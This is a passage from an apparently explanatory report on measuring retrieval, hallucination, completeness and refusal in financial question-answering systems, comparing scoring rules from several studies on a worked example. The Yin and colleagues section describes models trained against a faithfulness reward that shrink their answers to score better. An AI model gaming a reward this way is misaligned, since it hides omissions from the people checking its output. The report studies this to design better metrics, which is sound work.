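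To narrow the gap, Kobeissi and Langlais trained an embedding model on FinanceBench questions and their evidence pages. The model picks the 20 most promising pages, and the system then searches only those for passages. Page recall rose to 55%, and on the metric questions it reached 81%, compared with 68% for the ordinary search inside the right filing. The "right filing only" row is therefore an upper bound for the ordinary search, and a better method can beat it.

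The trained scorer did badly on the 14 of 150 questions that concerned earnings documents. Its page recall there was 10%, compared with 36% for the untrained combination. The researchers tested it only on filings it had not seen in training, but FinanceBench builds its metric questions from templates. The scorer may have learned which kind of page goes with each template, and it might do less well on questions that analysts word in their own way. *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering* (2026), the published version of the study, concludes that no single strategy closes the gap uniformly.

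In the last column, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the right pages and still got just 17 of the 50 numbers right, so at least as many failures came from writing as from search. GPT-4-Turbo got 85% of all 150 questions right in FinanceBench's oracle setting. The questions and scoring differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger model would have answered many more questions correctly from the retrieved pages. Kobeissi and Langlais tested only one writing model, so their results are better evidence about search than about how often a current system would answer correctly. The page scores also depend on FinanceBench's page numbers, so a wrong page number in the benchmark would look like a search failure.

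### Giving every system the same passages

Developers usually compare complete systems, which doesn't show whether the winner has better search or makes better use of the results. Shu and colleagues separated the two by testing every combination of four search methods and four reasoning methods on FinQA, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model throughout. Replacing keyword search with a vector search trained on financial passages added 6 to 7 percentage points, whichever reasoning method they used. Replacing direct answers with the best reasoning method, which chooses between written steps and code, added 15 to 16 points, whichever search method they used. On this benchmark, improving the reasoning helped about twice as much as improving the search.

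Better search and reasoning reduced some kinds of error but not errors on questions that needed several tables. The full system made 77 of these, out of 266 errors in total, and the basic system had made 76.

Sorting errors in this way does not always show which step failed. One question asked what share of revenue came from the Asia-Pacific segment. The search found the segment's revenue, $1,283 million, but missed the table with the company's total, $4,731 million. The model instead used $4,892 million from a nearby paragraph, a figure that left out the adjustment for sales between segments. Both the search and the model contributed to the error.

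Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, propose retrieval-equalized evaluation, in which every system receives the same passages. Their system, FinGround, breaks an answer into claims, checks each one against the evidence and rewrites those that fail. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence contradicts or does not cover. On FinQA, the rate for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning was 18.6% with its original search and 11.3% with FinGround's search. FinGround's rate was 3.6%.

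The total drop was 15 percentage points, with 7.3 from the better search and 7.7 from checking and rewriting. If the comparison had not equalized search, all 15 points would have looked like a benefit of checking. Self-RAG and CRAG showed a similar pattern. With FinGround's search, Self-RAG's rate fell from 22.1% to 13.7% and CRAG's from 23.8% to 14.9%.

FinGround can search again when it rewrites a claim, so some of the 7.7 points may come from extra searching.

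GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.8% with FinGround's search. FinGround itself scored 75.1%, which is the same within the margin of error, so all the gain in accuracy over the original GPT-4o set-up could have come from search. Checking made the answers better supported without making more of them correct. When Guo and colleagues had FinGround delete unsupported claims instead of rewriting them, the hallucination rate stayed at 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 70.2%.

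## How is a hallucination rate computed?

Published hallucination rates differ mainly in what counts as a hallucination and in whether the tester counts claims or answers. Guo and colleagues measured a rate of 18.6% for GPT-4o on FinQA. This is a share of claims, and it includes true claims that the passages do not support. Wang and colleagues measured a score of 0.047 for Qwen2.5-72B on OmniEval, which is a share of answers and leaves out wrong answers that came from a retrieved document. The two figures therefore do not show that Qwen hallucinates a quarter as often as GPT-4o.

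### Checking each claim against the passages

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a way to measure faithfulness without a reference answer, and many developers now use it. It takes two prompts to a language model. One asks the model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The other gives the model these statements together with the retrieved passages, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the passages support each statement. If S is the set of statements and V is the set of supported ones, faithfulness is

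F = |V| / |S|.

The passages support three of the five claims in the food company answer, but not the price increases or the factory, so F = 3/5 = 60%. Some studies report 1 − F as a hallucination rate, which here is 40%.

Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Human annotators chose the more faithful of two answers, and the method matched their choice 95% of the time. Simply asking ChatGPT to score faithfulness from 0 to 10 matched their choice 72% of the time. The task was fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with access to the page and the other without it. The test only checked which answer was more faithful, so it doesn't show that a score of 60% is accurate. Wikipedia introductions are also very different from balance sheets.

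Guo and colleagues sort claims into three groups instead of two. Their classifier labels a claim as supported, contradicted (the evidence conflicts with it) or unverifiable (there is no relevant evidence). If answer i has cᵢ claims, of which hᵢ are contradicted or unverifiable, then over N answers

hallucination rate = (h₁ + … + h_N) / (c₁ + … + c_N).

In the example, the claims about the price increases and the factory are unverifiable and no claim is contradicted, so the rate is again 2/5 = 40%. For a single answer, the rate equals 1 − F if both methods split and judge the claims in the same way. Over a whole test the two can differ, because Guo and colleagues pool all the claims, while averaging the faithfulness of each answer gives short and long answers equal weight. Suppose one answer has two claims, one unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported. The pooled rate is 1/20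 = 5%, but the average of the two answers' rates is 25%.

Both rates also depend on how the program splits the answer into claims. If it treats the price increases and the factory as a single claim, the example has one unsupported claim out of four, and the rate drops from 40% to 25%. Guo and colleagues used the same GPT-4o prompt to split every system's answers, so their own comparisons are fair, but other studies use other prompts.

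The splitter also has to keep the details that make a financial claim true or false. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents each claim as a company or other entity, a metric, a value and a date. In one example, a model gave the correct earnings per share for the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai, 70.86 yuan, but dated the figure May 15, 2025 instead of March 31. If the splitter drops the date, this claim passes. Among the errors that remained in the paper's own system, 55% were missing dates, 28% were wrong dates and 17% were wrong numbers.

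Some sentences cannot be checked. A warning that costs "could" rise is hard to call supported or unsupported, and such hedged language caused 52% of the false alarms in Guo and colleagues' system. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research agents, excludes forecasts, opinions and recommendations from the count. This probably gives a cleaner measure, but it makes the denominator smaller than in a study that counts every sentence.

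### Counting only claims that are also wrong

A stricter definition of hallucination requires a claim to fail two checks. LatticeFlow's *RAG Hallucination (Critical Information)* is a ready-made test for questions where a wrong answer carries legal, financial or safety risk. A judge model splits the answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. If they don't, it compares the claim with the reference answer. A claim scores 1 if it fails both checks, 0 if it passes either, and 0.5 if it is unsupported but partly correct. If the passages give 90 days as the deadline for a refund request and the model answers 30, the claim scores 1.

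Leaving aside the half points, the formula comes from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024):

hallucination = (claims in neither the passages nor the reference answer) / (all claims).

RAGChecker has a separate score, called self-knowledge, for claims that are in the reference answer but not in the passages. Every claim is either supported, or unsupported and correct, or unsupported and incorrect, so

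faithfulness + self-knowledge + hallucination = 1.

For the food company, faithfulness is 60%, self-knowledge is 40% and hallucination is 0%. The claims about the price increases and the factory now count as self-knowledge. The 12% margin is wrong, but a passage supports it, so it counts towards faithfulness. RAGChecker reports such errors as noise sensitivity, which is 1/5 = 20% here.

The judge checks whether a claim is correct only against the reference answer, so a true claim that is missing from the passages counts as a hallucination unless the reference answer includes it. For example, if the model had correctly added from memory that the food company's fiscal year ends in June, the formula would count this as a hallucination, because neither the passages nor the reference answer mentions it.

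Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for outside evidence. Their benchmark consists of 230 questions based on real requests, without reference answers. They put these to 18 configurations, each a combination of a model and a harness. An auditing model first looks for each claim in the agent's log, which contains everything that the agent's searches, tools and calculations returned. It then checks whether the claim is true, using outside sources where the log is not enough. There are four possible outcomes:

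- **Grounded:** the log supports the claim, whether or not it is true.
- **Verified but ungrounded:** the log does not support the claim, but other evidence does.
- **Unverified:** the log does not support the claim, and the auditor can neither confirm nor refute it.
- **Hallucinated:** the log does not support the claim, and other evidence contradicts it.

Unverified claims are a problem for any rate that depends on whether claims are true. In one answer, Kimi K3 put the yield on core property assets at 5% to 5.5%. Most of the sources gave higher yields, but a few prime deals were close to 5%, so the auditor marked the claim as unverified. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report an upper bound that counts unverified claims as hallucinations. For GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate is 0.03% of claims and the upper bound is 1.38%.

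### One verdict for the whole answer

Wang and colleagues judge each OmniEval answer as a whole. Their model grader gives a hallucination score of 1 if the answer is incorrect and the retrieved documents do not support it. It gives 0 if the answer is correct, or if it is incorrect but comes from a retrieved document. The average excludes answers to which the score does not apply. The food company answer is incorrect because of the margin, but the margin came from a retrieved press release, so the answer scores 0.

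Under this rule, a more accurate model can have a worse hallucination score. With the best search on the auto-generated questions, Llama 3.1-70B had the highest accuracy of the four models, 0.440, but also the worst hallucination score, 0.079. Yi-34B had the lowest accuracy, 0.340, but a better hallucination score, 0.060, because fewer of its answers were both wrong and unsupported.

The rule is harder to apply to miscalculations. Llama 3's wrong answer to the interest question used the rate from the right document but gave a total that the document does not support, so a grader could reasonably count it as a hallucination or not.

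The simplest whole-answer rule labels an answer as hallucinated if the passages don't support every part of it. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) notes that the RAGTruth dataset instead labels individual words.

### The same answer under each rule

RAGEval, a framework for generating and scoring tests, measures the share of points in the reference answer that the system's answer contradicts, whereas all the rules so far start from the system's answer. The food company's reference answer has six points, and the system contradicts only the operating margin, so the hallucination rate is 1 in 6. The missing currency loss does not count as a hallucination because the system omits it rather than contradicting it.

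| Rule | What it counts | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (Es and colleagues) | Supported claims | 3/5 = 60% |
| Claim-level rate (Guo and colleagues) | Contradicted or unverifiable claims | 2/5 = 40% |
| False claims (Fadeeva and colleagues) | Claims that are false, supported or not | 1/5 = 20% |
| LatticeFlow | Claims that are unsupported and incorrect | 0/5 = 0% |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Unsupported claims that other evidence contradicts | 0/5 = 0% |
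| OmniEval (Wang and colleagues) | 1 if the answer is wrong and unsupported | 0 |
| Yes-or-no label | Any unsupported content | Hallucinated |
| RAGEval | Points of the reference answer that the answer contradicts | 1/6 = 17% |

The same answer is 40% hallucinated, free of hallucination, or simply "hallucinated", and nobody has made a mistake.

Only two of these rules, the count of false claims and RAGEval's, penalize the 12% margin, although it is the claim most likely to mislead the analyst. One reason to leave it out is that the error comes from the document collection. A different language model would probably have repeated the figure, and the remedy is to remove old press releases or prefer recent ones. Zhou and colleagues found a real case in which an agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. The claim counts as grounded because it matched the reading notes the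 agent had retrieved on Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, but the book gives about 2.5% for those years and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

Across the 18 configurations, the auditor found 231 claims that were grounded but false, compared with roughly 1,270 hallucinated claims. Gemini 4 Argon had 38 grounded errors and about 45 hallucinations, so its hallucination rate covers only about half of the false claims the auditor found in its answers. Measuring how often answers mislead readers requires counting both kinds of error.

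Claim-level rates also make a single false claim look less serious in a longer answer. If the food company answer had included a made-up dividend, LatticeFlow's rate would have been 1 in 6, or 17%. The same dividend in a research note with 49 other, supported claims gives a rate of 2%. The note's reader is just as misled about the dividend, and a yes-or-no label would count both answers as hallucinated.

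If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a harness called Pi, p was 0.62% and the average answer had about 127 claims, so the formula predicts errors in about 55% of answers. Zhou and colleagues found them in 41.7%. The observed share is lower because errors cluster in some answers, but it is still far above 0.62%. The ranking of systems depends on which rate a tester uses:

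| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Claims that the log does not support | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 16.2% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 47 | 56.3% | 0.80% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 42 | 6.8% | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 3.5% | 0.62% | 41.7% |

DeepSeek on Pi has the best-supported claims of the four but also the most answers with an error, partly because its answers are longer. They are three times as long as the same model's answers on WorkBuddy, where a larger share of claims is false but fewer answers contain a false claim.

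Developers can also improve a score by changing the length of answers, without improving the model. Yin and colleagues trained a model to make fewer unsupported claims, with an added reward for including at least as many facts as the original model. Without this reward, answers shrank from an average of 13.5 facts to 12.0 on one test set, while the faithfulness score barely changed.

### When a true claim has no support

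The rules differ most on claims that are true but not in the passages, like the price increases. Guo and colleagues count these as hallucinations. They argue that accepting a claim because no evidence contradicts it would mistake missing evidence for agreement, which is unacceptable in regulated uses.

LatticeFlow disagrees, arguing that a correct claim from the model's training can still be useful to the reader, whereas a claim that is both unsupported and wrong misleads. The results from *AgenticFinBench* give this view some weight, since between 43% and 91% of the claims that the log did not support were true, depending on the configuration. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of true claims among its unsupported ones, and also the lowest hallucination rate. Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination would have raised its rate from 0.03% to 16.2% and ranked it behind DeepSeek on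 Pi, at 3.5%.

True but unsupported claims were most common on the easiest questions. Averaged over the 18 configurations, they made up about 36% of claims on the two simplest levels of difficulty, compared with 13% to 16% on the two hardest, where answers with a hallucinated claim were more frequent. The likely reason is that models answer easy questions from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 on DSH, for example, made no recorded tool call on a third of the questions. GPT-6 Astra told one user that the cost of capital includes the interest lenders charge and the return equity investors demand. This was not in any search result, but few analysts would call it a hallucination.

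The case for counting true but unsupported claims as hallucinations is much stronger for facts about a particular company, such as the food company's price increases, because these facts change and a reader cannot tell a remembered figure from an invented one. Guo and colleagues already sort claims by type, so a tester could apply different rules to definitions and company facts. Reporting true unsupported claims separately is simpler, as both RAGChecker and Zhou and colleagues do.

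Separate reporting requires a reference answer or an outside search to establish the truth, and either takes more work than checking the passages. It also requires a complete record of what the system retrieved. Zhou and colleagues had only partial logs for Seed-2.1-pro, and the auditor found support for less than 1% of its claims. Missing logs probably explain most of the unsupported claims, which may well have had sources.

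### Figures that no passage states

Figures that an answer calculates from the passages are hard to grade under every rule that checks support. In the food company example, a checker that looks for "20%" in the text will call the growth claim unsupported, and the hallucination rate rises from 40% to 60%. A checker that is too lenient will accept an incorrect figure of 25% because both revenue figures are in the text. Es and colleagues ask whether a claim "can be inferred" from the passages, which allows for calculations, but the grading model then has to do the arithmetic correctly.

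Guo and colleagues use a program to check the arithmetic. It matches the claim to one of 47 formula templates, such as the one for gross margin, finds the inputs in table cells and recalculates the result. The claim passes if it is within 0.5% of the recalculated value. If the tolerance is relative, this is strict for small percentages, since "20%" would fail when the exact growth is 20.3%.

On 200 computed claims, Guo and colleagues' system caught all the errors, while a general method that splits text into facts and treats them all alike caught 57%. The perfect result is probably optimistic, because the same system had an F1 score of 90.2% on computed claims elsewhere in the study. F1 here combines the share of flagged claims that are wrong with the share of wrong claims that are flagged. The two methods also differed in ways other than how they handled arithmetic.

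When a checker misses errors, the reported hallucination rate is too low. In Guo and colleagues' test set, 28.4% of computed claims were hallucinated, the highest rate of any claim type. A checker that caught only 57% of these errors and raised no false alarms would report about 16%. Computed claims made up 13.8% of the set, so these misses would lower the overall rate by less than 2 percentage points. The effect could be much larger on a benchmark like FinQA, which consists mostly of calculations.

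Zhou and colleagues accept a computed figure as grounded only if its inputs appear in the log. Kimi K3 told a user that shares of the toy maker Pop Mart were up 16.6% since the start of the year. The log contained recent prices but no price from the start of the year, so the claim was ungrounded. The log also contained a bank's report that the shares were down 18% at HK$153.7, and a later closing price of HK$155.1, which together imply a fall of about 17%. The model may have dropped a minus sign, in which case a checker that compared only the size of the number would have found only a small error.

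### Rates in recent finance studies

The table includes one published hallucination rate from a live Korean financial chatbot, whose errors human experts examined for *K-FinHallu* (2026).

| Study | What counts as hallucinated | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Claims that the evidence contradicts or does not cover | All claims | GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning: 18.6% on FinQA, 15.2% on TAT-QA, 22.4% on FinanceBench. FinGround: 3.6%, 3.8%, 4.9% |
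| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers that the documents do not support | Answers | Four models with the best search: 4.7% to 7.9% on auto-generated questions, 6.2% to 11.3% on human-annotated ones |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Claims that the log does not support and other evidence contradicts | All claims | 0.03% to 2.38% |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Answers with at least one such claim | Answers | 0.9% to 47.0% |
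| *K-FinHallu* | Answers that experts judged to be hallucinated | Answers | About 21.9%, an estimate |

Some studies report a score for support instead of a rate, and the score's name can be misleading. For Yin and colleagues' "faithfulness" score, GPT-4o gives each whole answer 100 points if it is fully correct, 60 if it is partly correct and 0 if it contains significant errors. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of claims that the passages supported. Their best model averaged 89.5 on one test set, which could mean that about 26% of the answers were partly correct and the rest fully correct, or that 10.5% contained significant errors and the rest were fully correct.

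Mansouri and colleagues report an average "response groundedness" of 90.4% on questions about company financials, but only 69.7% of the answers were accurate, so a system can score high on groundedness and still give many wrong answers.

Comparisons within one row of the table are reasonable because the questions, definition and grader are the same. Across rows, Guo and colleagues' rate is closest to the share of unsupported claims in *AgenticFinBench*, not to that study's hallucination rate. GPT-4o's 18.6% on FinQA and GPT-6 Astra's 16.2% measure roughly the same thing, but their similarity does not show that models barely improved in two years. FinQA questions ask for one calculation from a company's report, while GPT-6 Astra answered open-ended requests with about 32 claims each. Also, 91% of GPT-6 Astra's unsupported claims were true, and Guo and colleagues did not measure that share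 for GPT-4o.

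## How is completeness scored?

Suppose the system in the food company example had answered only that revenue grew 20% to $480 million. Both claims are true and supported by the retrieved passages, so faithfulness is 100% and every hallucination rule in the previous section gives a perfect result. But the analyst also asked why, and the answer gives no reasons. It leaves out the currency loss and the operating margin too, so the year may look better than it was.

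Omissions can do more harm when the question is about a product. If a bank customer asks whether she can close a fixed-term deposit early, the answer "yes" may be true and fully supported but still cost her money if it leaves out the penalty. To detect an omission, a tester needs to know what a full answer would contain, and usually takes this from the reference answer.

### Counting key points

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RAGEval*, have a language model split the reference answer into key points, usually three to five. A model grader then compares the system's answer with each point. It marks the point as covered if the answer states it correctly, contradicted if the answer gets it wrong, and missing if the answer doesn't mention it. With n key points,

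completeness = covered / n

hallucination = contradicted / n

irrelevance = missing / n = 1 − completeness − hallucination.

"Irrelevance" is a confusing name, because the score measures what the answer leaves out and not whether it wanders off topic.

The system's original answer about the food company covers four of the six points (revenue, growth, price increases and the factory), so its completeness is 4/6 = 67%. It contradicts the point about the margin, which gives the hallucination score of 1/6 = 17% from the previous section, and it omits the currency loss, which gives an irrelevance score of 1/6 = 17%. The two-claim answer scores 33% for completeness, 0% for hallucination and 67% for irrelevance.

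The three scores cover only what is in the reference answer. In an example from the grader's instructions, a bank's fee income fell by 21.6%, and the answer gives 20.7%, so the grader should mark that point as contradicted. The answer also puts the income at 5.105 billion yuan, but neither key point mentions the amount, so it doesn't affect the scores. A made-up dividend in the food company answer wouldn't affect them either. The grader doesn't see the retrieved passages, so the price increases count as covered even though the search found nothing about them. A tester therefore needs to check faithfulness separately.

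Completeness also depends on how much detail the reference answer includes. Another example in RAGEval's instructions asks which of two companies made the larger acquisition. The reference answer yields three key points, which are the company's name and the two amounts. An answer that gives only the right name answers the question but scores 33% for completeness. All points count equally, so missing a currency loss lowers the score no more than missing a detail that few readers need.

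Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on fictional financial, legal and medical documents, which GPT-4o had written from templates, so the models could not know the answers from training. GPT-4o did best, with a completeness of 79% in Chinese and 69% in English. In English it missed 17% of the key points and contradicted 14%, so a test that counted only contradictions would have left out more than half of its failures. Baichuan-2-7B beat GPT-4o on word overlap in Chinese, with a ROUGE-L of 38.3% compared with 21.3%, but its completeness was 60%.

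Some answers omit points because the search didn't retrieve the evidence for them. When Llama 3-8B received eight passages instead of two, its completeness on the English questions rose from 51% to 69%. The share of missing points fell from 26% to 17%, and that of contradicted points from 22% to 14%. In a separate comparison on the English financial documents, completeness reached 92% for simple factual questions but 54% to 60% for requests to summarize. The search had found only 50% to 58% of the evidence for the summaries, so a better model alone would probably not have closed the gap.

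To check the grader, three people each marked the key points for 210 answers. The grader's average scores were within four percentage points of theirs. This is good evidence for averages over many answers, but individual marks could still be wrong because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Precision and recall for claims

The Finance Agent Benchmark fails an answer that misses a single key point. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, instead give partial credit, and they also count claims that go beyond the reference answer. They trained five language models for finance and tested them on five sets of questions, including FinanceBench. A model grader sorts claims into four groups: correct (C), incorrect (I, in conflict with the reference), extra (E, only in the system's answer) and missing (M, only in the reference). Then

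accuracy = C / (C + I + E)

completeness = C / (C + I + M)

error rate = I / (C + I + E).

Accuracy works like precision, because it divides by the claims that the system made. Completeness works like recall, because it divides by the claims that it should have made. For three versions of the food company answer, the two methods give these scores:

| Answer | RAGEval: completeness, hallucination, irrelevance | Caillaut and colleagues: accuracy | Caillaut and colleagues: completeness |
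|---|---|---|---|
| The original five claims | 67%, 17%, 17% | 4/5 = 80% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Revenue and growth only | 33%, 0%, 67% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |
| The five claims plus a made-up dividend | 67%, 17%, 17% | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |

The made-up dividend now lowers accuracy, but a true extra claim, such as the month the fiscal year ends, would lower it just as much.

The two completeness scores can also differ. Two wrong figures for the margin would raise I to 2 and lower completeness to 4/7 = 57% under the claim-based formula. Completeness would stay at 67% under RAGEval's formula, which always divides by the number of key points.

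In the published results, each model's accuracy and completeness scores are within two percentage points of each other, probably because many of the questions ask for a single fact, which an answer either gets right or doesn't. The two scores should differ more on questions like the analyst's.

The results call for caution because accuracy and the error rate add up to more than 100% for three of the six models compared, which is impossible under these definitions. The base version of Llama 3.1-70B, for example, has an accuracy of 87% and an error rate of 34%. Either the grader applied the definitions inconsistently or the averages cover different sets of answers.

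Caillaut and colleagues also distrust their reference answers, because the grader scored them as less faithful to the documents than the models' answers. They conclude that a lower completeness score does not necessarily mean a worse answer. But the grader may penalize short answers, in which case it would have scored any short reference answers too low. In one case it gave the reply "$5,641" a faithfulness of 20% and a full sentence with the figure $9,108 a faithfulness of 100%. Both figures were in the passage, which did not say which year each belonged to.

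### A scale with three steps

In OmniEval, Wang and colleagues use a model to grade each answer as a whole instead of counting the points it covers. The model gives 1 if the answer addresses no relevant aspect of the question, 2 if it addresses some and 3 if it addresses them comprehensively. The grades are then rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, like the accuracy grades.

The middle grade is broad. The original food company answer addresses five of the six points and the two-claim answer addresses two, but both would get 0.5.

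The results on the auto-generated questions show a bigger problem:

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Completeness without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Completeness with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 0.157 | 0.506 | 0.340 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 0.359 | 0.576 | 0.410 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.379 | 0.602 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.324 | 0.528 | 0.440 | 0.593 |

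Without documents, Yi-34B was wrong most of the time but still scored 0.51 for completeness. With documents, its accuracy more than doubled, but its completeness rose by only 0.07. Across all eight rows and settings, accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 0.44, and completeness only from 0.51 to 0.63.

This is probably because an answer can address an aspect of a question and get it wrong. If someone asks about the fees and risks of a fund, a model can write a paragraph on each without knowing anything about that fund. The scale then measures whether an answer covers the right topics, and most fluent models cover them. Under RAGEval's definition, a wrong statement about the fees would count as a contradiction and add nothing to completeness.

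Part of the gap may also arise because the completeness average leaves out questions to which the score does not apply, so it covers a different, possibly easier, mix of questions from the accuracy average. Wang and colleagues also trained the grader on only about 320 labeled examples for five scores, which leaves roughly 64 for completeness.

### Completeness without a reference answer

All these methods need a reference answer or a grader that can recognise a good answer, and both are expensive for thousands of documents. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (Kazemi, Saad and colleagues, 2026) instead scores completeness with fixed rules that need neither reference answers nor a model grader. The task was to extract indicators such as greenhouse gas emissions and staff numbers from European companies' sustainability reports. Writing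 reference answers for the collection of 14,389 documents would have taken months.

Their test used 300 reports and 29 questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered every question for every report under 16 configurations, which combined four passage sizes with four numbers of retrieved passages. That makes 8,700 answers per configuration. The scoring has four layers:

- **Usable answers:** the share of responses that contain an answer of the right form. A response fails if it is empty, says "N/A", matches one of 20 refusal phrases, or lacks a digit when the question asks for a number.
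- **Filled fields:** for the 19 questions that ask for structured data, the share of fields that the model filled in.
- **Answers where the report has one:** many reports don't disclose a given indicator, and no search can find what isn't there. The method assumes that a report discloses an indicator if at least half of the 16 configurations gave a usable answer. A configuration's score is the share of these cases that it answered.
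- **Kinds of failure:** a count of unusable responses by type, such as refusals, empty replies and text in place of a number.

Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that a confident wrong answer scores as fully complete. Suppose a report gives a company's direct emissions as 5,200 tonnes and the model answers 52,000. The answer passes the first layer because it contains a digit and the second because it fills the field. The third layer counts it as found, and the fourth does not list it as a failure.

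The third layer can reward wrong answers. If eight configurations invent a figure that is not in the report, the method counts it as disclosed, and the configurations that correctly found nothing lose credit. Such shared errors are plausible because all 16 configurations use the same language model.

Increasing the retrieved text from ten passages of 256 tokens to forty passages of 2,048 tokens raised the share of usable answers from 48.7% to 73.2% and the third score from 68.4% to 95.2%. The researchers recommend forty passages of 1,024 tokens, which scored almost as high (70.5% and 94.6%) with about half the text. However, longer prompts contain more numbers that the model could wrongly copy, and the four layers do not measure whether the additional answers were right.

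A small audit suggests that many answers were not correct. Three other language models checked 30 answers from the recommended configuration against passages from the original reports, and each had to quote its evidence. At least two of them agreed on a verdict for 25 answers, judging 6 correct, 3 partly correct, 10 incorrect and 6 impossible to verify from the passages. The models also checked 15 cases in which the third layer had assumed that a report disclosed an indicator. They agreed on 12 cases, and in 8 of those they found that the report did not disclose the indicator. The samples are far too small to estimate accuracy, and the models saw only selected passages, so they may have missed some disclosures.

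The method is still useful for finding configurations that leave many fields empty. But it mainly measures how often the system answers, so tuning on this score alone favors systems that guess over systems that report finding nothing.

### Rewarding a model for saying enough

Developers who train a model only to avoid unsupported claims can run into the opposite problem, because a model that says less has fewer chances to be wrong. Yin and colleagues, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, designed their training to prevent this. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A second model, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into facts and checks each fact against the retrieved documents. If w facts lack support, the first reward is

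r₁ = e^(−η · min(w, γ)),

where η sets how fast the reward falls and γ caps the penalty. An answer with no unsupported facts gets 1, even if it contains only one fact. The second reward, r₂, is 1 if the answer has at least as many facts as the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the two.

For example, let η be 0.5 and suppose the untrained model's answer has 13 facts. A long new answer with 13 facts, two of them unsupported, gets r₁ = e^(−1) = 0.37, and a short one with five supported facts gets 1. With the first reward alone, training would favor the short answer. Averaging both rewards gives the long answer (0.37 + 1)/2 = 0.68 and the short one (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

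The long answer scores higher whatever the values of η and γ. An answer with enough facts always gets a total above 0.5 because r₁ never reaches zero, while a shorter answer never gets more than 0.5. The design therefore puts length first and uses support to choose among answers that are long enough.

Yin and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 examples and tested them on FDD, a public set of 1,461 questions about stock data, and on FDD-ANT, 2,000 questions from the company's own business. GPT-4o scored the answers for support, giving 100, 60 or 0 points as described in the previous section, and counted the facts.

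| Model | FDD: support score | FDD: facts per answer | FDD-ANT: support score | FDD-ANT: facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, untrained | 80.0 | 11.4 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| First reward only | 83.2 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Both rewards | 83.6 | 11.7 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86.5 | 13.4 | 90.2 | 10.8 |
| First reward only | 89.0 | 12.0 | 91.9 | 11.2 |
| Both rewards | 89.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 12.3 |

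On FDD, both models included about a tenth fewer facts after training with the first reward alone, and adding the second reward reversed the loss. On FDD-ANT, the models included slightly more facts after training even without the second reward, so the tendency towards short answers does not always appear. At this scale, the models could include more facts without a lower support score, though some of the gaps in support between training with and without the second reward are only half a point.

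The second reward counts facts whether or not they are supported or matter to the user. A model could drop the food company's currency loss, mention the number of factories instead, and keep the full reward. A tester would notice the change only by comparing the answer with a list of key points.

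## How is refusal scored?

When the search finds nothing useful, no answer can be both complete and supported, and a good system says that it cannot answer. To score this, a tester needs some questions for which the retrieved passages contain the evidence and some for which they don't. The system can answer or decline each question, which gives four outcomes:

| | The system answers | The system declines |
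|---|---|---|
| The passages contain the evidence | Right or wrong answer | False refusal |
| The passages lack the evidence | False acceptance | Correct refusal |

A single accuracy figure hides most of this. In an invented test of 100 questions, 80 have evidence and 20 don't:

| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | False refusals | Correct refusals | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
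| Cautious | 70 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Eager | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Both systems have an accuracy of 70% on the 100 questions, but the cautious one gave four wrong or unsupported answers and the eager one gave 30. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 differed in the same way on FinanceBench, although both scored 19%. Counting correct refusals as correct raises the cautious system's score to 88%, but this doesn't show that it refused eight users needlessly.

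Reporting two rates, each with its own denominator, is clearer. The cautious system's false refusal rate is 8/80 = 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 2/20 = 10%. The eager system's rates are 0% and 100%. Neither rate means much alone, because a system that declines everything never makes a false acceptance.

### Altered questions and missing documents

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) introduced FailSafeQA, a test of both abilities, in *Expect the Unexpected*. They work at Writer, which develops its own language models. The test has 220 cases based on 10-K filings from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, each cut to about 25,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions and reference answers, and the team kept only those supported by quotes from the filing. Requests for information make up 83% of the questions, and the other 17% are requests to write something, such as a blog post.

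There is no search step, because the prompt contains the whole shortened filing. Each case comes in seven versions. In five of them, the model should answer:

- **Original:** the question and the filing are unchanged.
- **Misspelled:** the question contains typing errors.
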